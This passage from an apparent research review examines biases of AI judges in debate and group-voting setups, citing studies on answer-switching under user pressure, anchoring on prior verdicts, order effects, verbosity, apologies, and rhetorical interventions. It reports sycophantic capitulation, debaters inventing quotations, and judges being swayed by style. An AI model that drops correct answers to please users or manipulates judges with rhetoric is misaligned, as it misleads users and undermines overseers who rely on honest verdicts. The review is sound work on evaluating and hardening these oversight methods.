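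The most persuasive challenge was the user just saying what the answer should be, without giving reasons. Models adopted that answer 84.5% of the time and abandoned three quarters of their right answers. The impersonal answer-only challenge contained the same information, a single letter, but models switched only 24.1% of the time. Tone may not be the only cause, because the impersonal version also asked the model to take its earlier analysis into account. Models may treat a bare assertion as a correction and accept it without assessing it.

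Starting from 50%, final accuracy differs by less than a point between these two challenges. Starting from 80%, it differs by 35 points.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist unsupported claims better. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) added a confident false claim from a supposed expert to 1,302 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 adopted the false answer in 80% of cases, GPT-5 in 4%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each in 11% or less.

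However, the claim was part of the question, so these models had no earlier answer for a user to dispute. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, GPT-4.1 gave up 46.6% of its right answers when a user told it what the answer should be. The questions also differed. Celebi and colleagues picked the false option by a fixed rule, while Kim and Khashabi used wrong answers that another model had given, which may be more plausible. A low rate in the single-prompt test therefore does not guarantee that a judge will keep an answer it has already given when a user disputes it.

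The problem persists in 2026. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing them to agree. The models either gave way over time or, when instructed to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. The researchers favoured scenarios that another model had failed, so the results are better evidence that current models can give way than of how often they do. The topics were mostly everyday advice, not debates with known answers.

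### Showing or hiding the prior answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a visible prior answer. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then made a final choice in response to a second prompt, with its first answer either still visible in the conversation or replaced with "xx".

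The second prompt also described advice from another model. This advice supported the first answer, opposed it, or was replaced by "xx". The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy. They ran 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations and recorded how often the final answer differed from the first.

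| Advice | Answer changed, prior answer hidden | Answer changed, prior answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | About 12% | 0% |
| Supporting | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.) With no advice and no visible prior answer, changes of answer come from random sampling and the altered prompt. Showing the prior answer eliminated these changes and more than halved the rate of change under opposing advice.

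Showing the model its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two options and adjusted these to match its actual accuracy.

The larger models GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it. All of these models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current judges.

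### Too much weight on opposing advice

When the prior answer was hidden, Gemma made the opposite error. Suppose its confidence in an answer is 0.80 and an adviser with 70% accuracy prefers the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.63.

The model should therefore keep its answer. After opposing advice, however, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires. In this example, a fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. After supporting advice, its confidence moved about 1.1 times as far as it should.

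An ideal judge would switch only if its own confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was much higher than that:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | An ideal judge switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser that is right 50% of the time on two-option questions does no better than chance, yet it could still change the model's answer.

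A model can give too much weight to both its own visible answer and opposing advice. When its earlier answer was visible, the model's confidence still moved about twice as far as it should have after opposing advice, after allowing for the boost from seeing that answer. The boost was larger than this overreaction, so its final confidence was on average 0.09 too high. When the answer was hidden, its confidence after opposing advice was 0.30 too low. A judge whose switch rate looks reasonable may therefore have two biases that offset each other, and changing the prompt could remove only one of them.

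### Whose answer it is

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the effect of the visible answer. One was that the model copies the answer without rereading the question. To check this, they had it pick the even number out of two, a task it always got right, and sometimes displayed the wrong number as its first answer. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of these cases, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its real one, so it was not merely copying.

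A second possible explanation was that the model gives more weight to the prompt than to what it learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the prior answer were both in the prompt. The bias remained. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the prior answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

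The effect disappeared only when the prompt said that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The rates of change were then 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues attribute it to a drive for self-consistency, but the experiment is better evidence of when the bias occurs than of why.

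But earlier verdicts can influence a judge in other ways. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a "prior score" to the information accompanying a text, without presenting it as the judge's own. These prior scores were random and always below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven of eight models gave lower scores on average when shown one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points. The prompt also called the text a revision and numbered the attempt, which may explain part of the drop.

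They found a similar effect for categories. GPT-4.1 checked 222 messages that an older model had misclassified, and corrected 21.6% of the errors when it did not see the old label but only 11.3% when it did. In a separate set, showing it a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A judge can therefore lean towards an earlier verdict even when that verdict was not its own.

The results do not directly contradict those of Kumaran and colleagues, because the models, tasks and wording differed. A label in a compliance system may look like the finding of an earlier review, while another model's guess about a latitude has little authority.

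### Judges on questions without consensus

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) reported that judges kept their initial stance whichever models debated. The questions, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, had two defensible answers and no consensus among people. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a judge picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and averaged the results over both listing orders.

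Researchers measured the share of debates that ended in a tie for each combination of judge and debaters. The share depended mainly on the judge and hardly changed with the debaters. They concluded that a judge's stance probably comes from the judge and not from the arguments.

The tie rate does not fully support this conclusion. It shows that a judge takes sides about equally often with different debaters, but a judge that declares ties in 30 of 100 debates could do so again with new debaters while reversing many of the other 70 verdicts. The judges also gave no answer before the debate, so they had no recorded stance to keep.

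The subjective debates of Carro and colleagues provide stronger evidence. The judge usually picked the same side of a question across different pairings of debaters. It had not stated an answer beforehand either, so hiding an earlier answer would not remove this kind of persistence.

### When each error is likely to prevail

Kumaran and colleagues showed that models are more likely to keep their own answer when they can see it and when they are confident. Kim and Khashabi showed that models switch much more often when an opposing answer is asserted directly than when the same answer is presented for assessment. Their results also differ greatly between models. When a follow-up gave the full reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini switched in 34.4% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 86.0%.

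Neither experiment used a judged debate, so how these influences combine in one can only be inferred. In a debate, both sides have an advocate, and the judge's instructions usually present the speeches as material to assess. If the judge's own answer is visible above the transcript, the judge seems more likely to err by wrongly keeping that answer than by wrongly abandoning it, because nobody is contradicting it personally and it can read the speeches on its side as confirmation.

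If a program passes each speech to the judge as a new user message, an attack on the judge's current answer looks like an objection from the user. The judge then seems more likely to abandon its answer, especially if the speech is short and assertive. The latest speech would also have an advantage unrelated to its place in a transcript. A designer could test this by sending the same speeches once as user messages and once as a labelled transcript, with the judge's prior answer visible in both.

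### The belief-adjustment model

A judge asked for a verdict after every round enters each later round having already given an answer. Research on human judgement gives reason to expect that this changes the result. The best-known account is Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992). *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises their work as showing that order can give extra weight to either early evidence (primacy) or late evidence (recency).

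In the model, a person starts with a belief and adjusts it after each piece of evidence:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ is the strength of the belief after the kth piece of evidence, from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is its strength before. The term s(xₖ) is how strongly the person thinks the evidence xₖ supports or opposes the belief. R is the reference point, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. When people treat evidence as for or against a claim, R is 0 and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to +1.

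The weight given to new evidence depends on the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. In the simplest version, the weight is 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for supporting evidence and Sₖ₋₁ for opposing evidence. The same objection therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

Let S be the degree of belief that the *Halcyon* turned back because of the illness. S starts at 0.5. One argument for the illness has a strength of +0.5, and another for the fog has a strength of −0.5.

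- If the argument for the illness comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and then falls to 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.
- If the argument for the fog comes first, belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and then rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

The arguments are equally strong, but the final belief favors the later one in both orders. In this version, the two final beliefs always differ by the product of the arguments' strengths, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whatever the starting belief. Under Bayes' rule, the order would not matter. If one argument raised the belief from 0.50 to 0.75, an equally strong opposing argument would return it to 0.50, and the reverse order would also end at 0.50.

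This recency effect applies to people who respond after each piece of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted primacy for people who respond only once, after a short and simple series, because the first piece forms an impression that later pieces can only adjust. They predicted recency for complex evidence even when people respond only at the end, because people still have to work through it piece by piece.

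The results of *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, 2021) agree with the prediction for step-by-step responses. Participants received two pieces of evidence from opposing speakers, answered after each one, and gave more weight to the second.

The model of human judgement can be extended to debates, where its prediction depends on when the judge must answer. Answering after every speech should favour the last speaker. Answering after every round, with one speech from each side, should favour whichever side did better in the final round. Language models may not follow this pattern.

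### Order effects in language models

Current language models differ in how the position of evidence affects their stated beliefs. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a series of ten, with neutral filler in the other places. Qwen3's stated belief changed more when the evidence came first, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Claude Opus 5 responded more to later evidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. Ibis0 responded more to early evidence when it answered directly and to later evidence when it reasoned first.

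Each series contained only one piece of relevant evidence, so the experiment does not show what happens when two arguments conflict. It does suggest that a designer cannot assume either primacy or recency for an untested judge.

*Elicitation Matters* (2026) recorded a language model's beliefs after each new observation about an unknown mathematical function. The model's final beliefs could change with the order of the observations, unlike those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that ended in the same state whatever the order. The language model was always questioned step by step, so we can't tell from this comparison whether asking it only once, at the end, would have made it less sensitive to order.

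### Early answers in multi-turn conversations

The closest test of verdict timing comes from medicine. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 patient cases into pieces and gave the pieces one at a time to each of 11 models. In one condition, the model saw the diagnostic question at the start. It was told to wait for enough information, but could answer at any turn and revise its answer later. In the other, it saw the question only with the last piece and answered once.

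Models often answered too soon. Over 55% of first answers came in the first two turns. The table shows accuracy on the 600 cases from MedQA for the six models that almost always gave an answer in both conditions.

| Model | Whole case at once | First answer, question shown early | Final answer, question shown early | Single answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
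| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Med42-v2-8B | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.5% | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% |

The last two columns give a fairer comparison than the first answers, which Fang and colleagues emphasise, because by then the model has seen the whole case in both conditions. The first answers rest on less information, so they would be worse even for an unbiased reader. Answering early did little or no lasting harm to the first three models, and GPT-OSS-20B ended slightly higher. The other three finished 10 to 14 points lower than when they answered once at the end, and seem to have recovered less well from their early answers.

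That explanation is uncertain, because the two conditions also differ in when the model learns the question. Knowing the question early could help a model pick out relevant details or lead it to overlook others. A debate judge knows the question throughout. The pieces of a medical case also come from one neutral account, whereas debaters choose and interpret evidence to suit their side.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which gave models the details of a task gradually, found both of the errors that a judge with a prior answer can make. The models relied too heavily on their own mistaken attempts, and they also adjusted too much to the latest message and neglected those in the middle. Models that attempted an answer earlier did worse in the end, but this is a correlation, because the models chose when to answer and some tasks may have encouraged both early answers and mistakes.

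*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) discusses related work in which removing all of a model's earlier replies sometimes did not reduce the quality of the conversation. If the same is true of judges, a program could collect interim verdicts without showing them to the judge later.

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an adjudicator rules on every pair of challenge and rebuttal but holds no belief of its own about the question being debated. Having no belief of its own may make it less attached to an answer, though its earlier rulings could still influence later ones if they remain in view.

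No debate study appears to have compared verdicts given after every round with a single final verdict on the same transcripts. Michael and colleagues collected probabilities after each round, but their judges were human, and the debaters could see the probabilities and respond to them. A direct test would give finished transcripts to three groups of AI judges. The first group would answer only at the end. The second would answer after every round with its earlier verdicts in view, and the third would answer after every round with those verdicts blanked out, as in the experiment of Kumaran and colleagues. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of seeing earlier verdicts, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of being asked repeatedly.

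## Length, style and quoted evidence

A judge that answers only once and reads each debate in both orders can still be influenced by how the two sides write. In the *Halcyon* debate, for example, the verdict might change if Debater A padded its speeches or called the fog "the proximate causal factor", even though the ship's log stayed the same.

A swap test does not detect this kind of influence, because a judge that favours the longer side picks it in both orders and its verdicts count as consistent. To measure the effect of style, a researcher has to rewrite one side's speeches, keep the opponent's the same, and compare the verdicts. It is hard to change the style without also changing the argument.

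### Length and content

Khan and colleagues limited the length of speeches because they could not interpret some of their early results. In one method, another model criticised a debater's draft, which the debater then revised. The revised arguments won more often but were also much longer, so either better reasoning or a preference for length could have explained the wins.

A tournament on 291 questions tested whether length mattered. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, both since replaced, debated with targets of 100, 200 or 300 words per speech, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. Debaters with higher word targets earned higher ratings. Khan and colleagues call this a verbosity bias, meaning that judges favour longer arguments even when they are worse. The tournament alone does not establish that, because a debater with 300 words can also make more points and quote more of the story, and a judge should give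 weight to both.

To test the effect of length alone, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 AI judges which of two replies to a risky request was safer, and had another model lengthen some of the replies without changing their meaning. When the two replies came from different systems, lengthening one system's replies lowered its win rate by at most about two points and never raised it noticeably. GPT-4 Turbo was a judge in both studies, so its apparent preference for long debate speeches may partly be a preference for the content of the extra words. However, judging safety is a different task, and a long speech may seem more thorough in a debate than a long reply does in a safety comparison.

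In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for about 100 words per speech and rejected speeches shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so a three-round transcript had a maximum of 900 words in both debate and consultancy.

These limits still allow one speech to be twice as long as the other. GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to the target, but other models varied more, and revised arguments tended to be longer. Uneven length matters most when different models debate each other, because one of them may consistently write more.

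### Apologies and invented sources

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also added short phrases to replies. One was an apology for being unable to respond, which they placed before a harmful reply that they otherwise left unchanged. Their 576 prompts covered misinformation, self-harm and three other safety areas.

In the first test, each reply competed against a copy of itself with the apology added. The two were equally safe, so the right verdict was a tie. The second test compared replies from two different systems, with the apology added to all of one system's replies. The table shows the results for seven of the 11 judges. The first column of numbers is the percentage of pairs the copy with the apology won minus the percentage it lost, and the second is the change in win rate for the system whose replies included the apology.

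| Judge | Near-identical replies | Replies from different systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The 98% that the paper's abstract reports as the largest effect comes from the first test, where the apology was the only difference between the replies. In the second test, the replies also differed in substance, and the apology's largest effect was 15 points. Listing position had a larger effect in that test, up to 29 points.

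The judges had probably learned to associate apologies with safety, because models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and agreement with human raters did not predict resistance either.

The experiment did not involve debates, where an apology means something different. Khan and colleagues found that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, so a judge swayed by a debater's apology for its position may be responding to real evidence. The experiment suggests that wording can decide a debate between evenly matched sides, but it does not show how often this happens.

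Another addition was an invented source, such as a statement that the reply was based on "Wikipedia and academic research", with a made-up reference. No judge meaningfully preferred replies with an invented source, and several marked them down, by as much as eight points when the replies came from different systems. An unsupported citation may therefore count against a debater. In many debates, though, the judge also sees a label confirming the quotation.

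### Quotations marked as genuine

Khan and colleagues verified quotations because their judges could not read the story. Without some check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent events that made it seem right, and the judge could not tell.

Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations by giving GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, transcripts containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The debaters' own prose thus helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues still used both quotations and arguments in their main experiments because people find such transcripts more natural to read.

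The check works only if the judge takes it into account. Despite instructions to trust only verified quotations, the judges sometimes believed unverified ones, which Khan and colleagues describe as a form of sycophancy. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and preferred longer ones, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or made them up.

A verified quotation can also mislead. In the *Halcyon* debate, Debater A could quote "speed reduced" from the entry for 09:14 and stop before "course held". The program would find the words in the log and mark them verified, although the full entry counts against Debater A. Debater B can correct this by quoting the rest, but only if it has a speech left.

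When human judges picked the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Choosing good ones would be even harder with more evidence to search. The stories were about 8,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads), far shorter than the literature on a scientific question.

The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the quoted words and how much from the label, because no transcript contained the same quotations without labels. A direct test would add a genuine but irrelevant quotation to one side's speech, with and without the label. If the label alone won verdicts, debaters trained on those verdicts would learn to fill their speeches with verified but irrelevant quotations.

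For claims that have no text to quote, Khan and colleagues suggest other kinds of evidence, such as simulations for mathematical arguments or experimental data for physics.

### Ranking arguments by what attacks and supports them

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* measured how an argument's length and position affect how a model assesses it. The models ranked all the arguments in a debate by strength instead of picking a winner, and the researchers compared each ranking with one from QuAD, a formal method for scoring arguments.

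QuAD represents a debate as a network of arguments that attack or support each other. Every argument here starts with a score of 0.5. An attacking argument with score v multiplies its target's starting score by 1 − v, and a supporting argument with score v moves its target's starting score a fraction v of the way towards 1.

In a QuAD calculation, the claim that the *Halcyon* turned back because of fog and the objection that the ferry had already sailed on through the fog each start with a score of 0.5. The objection lowers the claim's score to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If someone then attacks the objection by arguing that a captain slows down before deciding to turn, the objection drops to 0.25 and the claim rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The calculation never uses the ship's log, because QuAD scores depend on an argument's place in the network, not on whether it is true. A model that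 departs from these scores is therefore not necessarily a worse judge of the facts.

The test used 19 debates from the website DebatePedia, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) received a numbered list of arguments without the links between them.

The researchers gave the model three examples of ranked debates in some prompts, and in others told it to work step by step and list which arguments attacked or supported which before ranking them. The table shows the average rank correlation with QuAD on the DebatePedia debates, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

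| Arguments | Plain instructions | Three examples | Step by step | Three examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Second quarter by length | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Third quarter by length | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Longest quarter | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Earliest quarter | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Second quarter by place | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
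| Third quarter by place | −0.04 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Latest quarter | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

With plain instructions, the models were best at ranking short arguments. Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation for every length and cut the gap between the best and worst length quarters from 0.31 to 0.06.

With this combination, the correlations rose in every part of the debate, but the gap between the best and worst quarters hardly changed, from 0.35 to 0.31. The paper says the combination also reduced the bias from an argument's position in the debate, but each quarter contains only about 60 arguments, so small differences may be due to chance.

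These correlations measure how well the models ranked arguments of a given length, not whether they ranked long arguments too high. They therefore neither support nor contradict the verbosity bias that Khan and colleagues describe.

Correlation was also lower when the whole debate was longer. With the best prompt, it averaged 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for the act with 33 and 0.33 for the act with 39. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing any links and tested Llama 3 70B again with the same prompt, its correlation also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model seems to have inferred some of the links from the order of the arguments.

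One possible remedy is to give the judge a map of the links along with the speeches. The models could draw such maps to some extent. On DebatePedia, their F1 score for finding links rose from 0.31 without examples to 0.71 with three. Prompts that produced better maps also produced better rankings, but no condition supplied a correct map, so it is unclear whether one would improve a judge's decision. A map drawn by a model would also pass that model's errors on to the judge.

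### Four rhetorical styles in detective stories

The detective-story study by Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, tested rhetoric in actual debates with human judges. Two AI debaters argued about a short mystery, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They took turns describing the case, making their accusations and rebutting each other, giving six speeches in total. The judges read the debate but not the story.

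The researchers wrote four kinds of intervention. The examples below apply them to the side that blames the fog for the *Halcyon*'s return.

| Intervention | What the debater does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to an early fact as the point of comparison | "Whatever happened later, the log first reports dense fog." |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in technical or legal terms | "Impaired visibility was the proximate causal factor." |
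| Fallacy | Uses one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning | "The fog came first and the ferry then turned, so the fog was the reason." |
| Verbosity | Adds a second supporting reason and explains it at length | "The crew also slowed down, which confirms that they considered the fog dangerous." |

Each of four stories had one debate without any intervention. For each of four interventions, the researchers then made two versions of that debate favouring one side and two favouring the other, giving 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates in total. They rewrote only the favoured side's accusation and rebuttal.

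Of 400 participants, 369 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast. Each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the right side. The analysis used the model

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + βX,

where P is the probability of choosing side A, the side that speaks first. X is +1 if the intervention favours side A, −1 if it favours side B, and 0 if there is none. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. They imply that judges choose side A 69.3% of the time when the rhetoric favours it and 52.0% when it favours side B. Half the difference is 8.6 points, the average shift towards the favoured side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points (p = 0.002).

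No single intervention had a statistically significant effect:

| Intervention | Shift towards the favoured side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Only about 75 people judged each kind, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The estimates are all in the same direction, and the study found no evidence that they differ. Verbosity has the largest estimate, but the added text also included another reason and more facts, so some of its effect may be a sensible response to a fuller case.

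The pooled figure of 8.6 points depends on comparing debates that favour side A with debates that favour side B. The debates without rhetoric fit the model less well. Judges chose side A in 71% of them, compared with 67% when the rhetoric favoured A and 50% when it favoured B. Relative to debates without rhetoric, the rhetoric therefore helped side B by 21 points and did not help side A. Only 72 people judged the debates without rhetoric, so this imbalance could be due to chance. Even so, 8.6 points is not a reliable estimate of how much a debater would gain by adopting one of these styles.

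In debates with an intervention, only 30% of judges correctly identified the side that used the rhetoric. These judges chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), so recognising the rhetoric may have protected them from it. However, judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. The judges who recognised the rhetoric were also hardly more accurate about the culprit than the others (52% against 51%).

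### AI judges as a filter

The researchers used AI judges to select the debates, so the study does not estimate how susceptible AI judges are to rhetoric. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, read each plain debate and its rewritten version. A rewritten debate passed only if at least one model moved towards the favoured side and none moved away. The researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. Every debate in the final set therefore changed at least one AI judge's verdict, regardless of how often such rhetoric works in general.

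Rewritten debates could also pass this filter by chance. Suppose three of the six models initially choose the favoured side, three choose the other, and each changes its verdict at random 10% of the time. The probability that at least one model switches to the favoured side is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the probability that none switches away from it is 0.9³, or 73%. About 20% of rewritten debates would then pass even if the rhetoric had no effect, so a researcher would need about five attempts on average to get one.

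The filter affects the human result too. It selected debates for their potential to influence, so the styles may have affected people more than they would in unselected debates. Liu and colleagues planned to compare human and AI judges but did not analyse the comparison.

### Accuracy and the first speaker

Human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues write that balancing the speaking order let them estimate its effect without confounding.

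But no story appeared in both orders, so the gap could still come from differences between the stories. The correct side spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, where accuracy was 72% and 66%. It spoke second in the stories about a briefcase and a trophy, where accuracy was 29% and 51%. These figures cover the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

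More judges would not resolve the question, because speaking order varied only between stories. There are six ways to choose which two of the four stories have the correct side speak first, so even if speaking order had no effect, those two would have the highest accuracy in one assignment out of six. The study reports p < 0.001 because its test treats the 369 verdicts as independent evidence about speaking order.

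The paper's other data conflict on how hard the stories were. On the website that published the mysteries, readers of the full stories had voted on the suspects. Counting only guilty votes for the two suspects in each debate, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the first pair of stories and 58% and 86% in the second. By this measure, the two pairs were about equally difficult, which supports a real advantage for the first speaker. But the debate judges saw only the speeches, and the evidence they could use differed between the pairs. In explaining their decisions, 53 judges cited mainly physical evidence in the first pair, such as the marks of high heels in a carpet, compared with three in the second.

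In the plain debates, which had not passed through the filter for persuasive rhetoric, the six AI judges were right more often when the correct side spoke second (8 of 12 verdicts) than when it spoke first (5 of 12). With only four debates, this difference may be chance, but it gives no reason to expect AI judges to share the human preference for the first speaker.

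## Groups of models that debate and then vote

In a group debate, the models that argue also vote, and from the second round on, each has an earlier answer to defend or give up. This arrangement is common. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a designated judge makes the final decision in 39.1% of multi-agent debate systems. In most of the others, the group decides, either alone or with a judge.

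Speaking order and listing position can both affect the outcome, but in different ways.

### A round-robin round and a synchronous round

Suppose three models play the mate, the engineer and the navigator of the *Halcyon*. If asked separately, the mate and the engineer would blame the fog, and the navigator would correctly answer that a passenger fell ill.

In a round-robin round, the models speak one after another. The mate sees only the question and answers "fog". The engineer reads that answer and gives the same one. The navigator then reads two matching answers before giving its own. If it goes along with them, nobody mentions the illness, and the later rounds contain no other answer to consider.

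In a synchronous round, all three models answer at the same time, so the navigator gives its answer and reasons before seeing the other replies. In the next round, each model reads the other two answers and updates its own. The prompts in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) present the others' solutions as "additional advice". A program has to paste these solutions into the prompt in some order, and that order can matter even though no model answered first.

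### A strong model that speaks first or last

*When Order Matters* (September 2026) measured how speaking order affects round-robin debates. Each group had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. Seven models were combined into ten such pairings, including Gemini 3 Flash with two copies of GPT-4o-mini. Each group debated 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering academic subjects, graduate-level science and algebra. Every model spoke once per round for four rounds, with the strong model going either first or last. The majority answer in the final round became the group's answer.

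To measure influence, the researchers also asked each model every question separately. They kept the questions where the strong and weak models' separate answers differed and the group's final answer matched one of them, about 45% of the total. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the final answer matched the strong model's separate answer. Since the weak copies have two of the three votes, the strong model's answer can win only if at least one of them votes for it.

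| Benchmark | Influence, strong model first | Influence, strong model last | Accuracy, strong model first | Accuracy, strong model last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.2% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.8% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The strong model had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark. The difference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SuperGPQA. In a group with two copies of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash's influence was 80% when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last. Speaking order generally mattered more when the models were closer in ability.

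Accuracy was less sensitive to the order. It was higher with the strong model first in 30 of the 40 combinations, equal in two and lower in eight. A 21-point difference on 45% of the questions means the order changed which side won on about 9% of all questions. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points because the strong model's answer is sometimes wrong too.

Even when the strong model spoke last, the group was more accurate than the strong model alone, which scored 62.3%. The paper takes this as a sign that the weak models contribute useful information. However, the strong model answered only once when alone, with a very brief explanation, but four times in the group. Having it revise its answer three times alone would show how much of the gain comes from the weak models.

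The paper calls the result a first-speaker bias, but part of the effect may come from a tendency to follow a majority. When the strong model speaks last, it has usually just read the same answer from two copies of one model, whereas it has read no other answers when it speaks first. Testing groups with one weak and one strong model would help separate the two explanations.

### Making the strong model less agreeable

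The researchers then tried to restore the strong model's influence when it speaks last. They gave it a personality prompt with "agreeableness" set to low, instructing it to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence. They also tested the opposite prompt on the strong model, and both prompts on the weak models. The table shows the changes compared with the ordinary debate in which the strong model speaks last.

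| Personality prompt | Strong model's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model less agreeable | +9.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Strong model more agreeable | −11.1 points | −5.1 points |
| Weak models less agreeable | −4.8 points | −2.4 points |
| Weak models more agreeable | +3.8 points | 0.0 points |
| Strong model less agreeable, weak models more | +12.6 points | +0.8 points |

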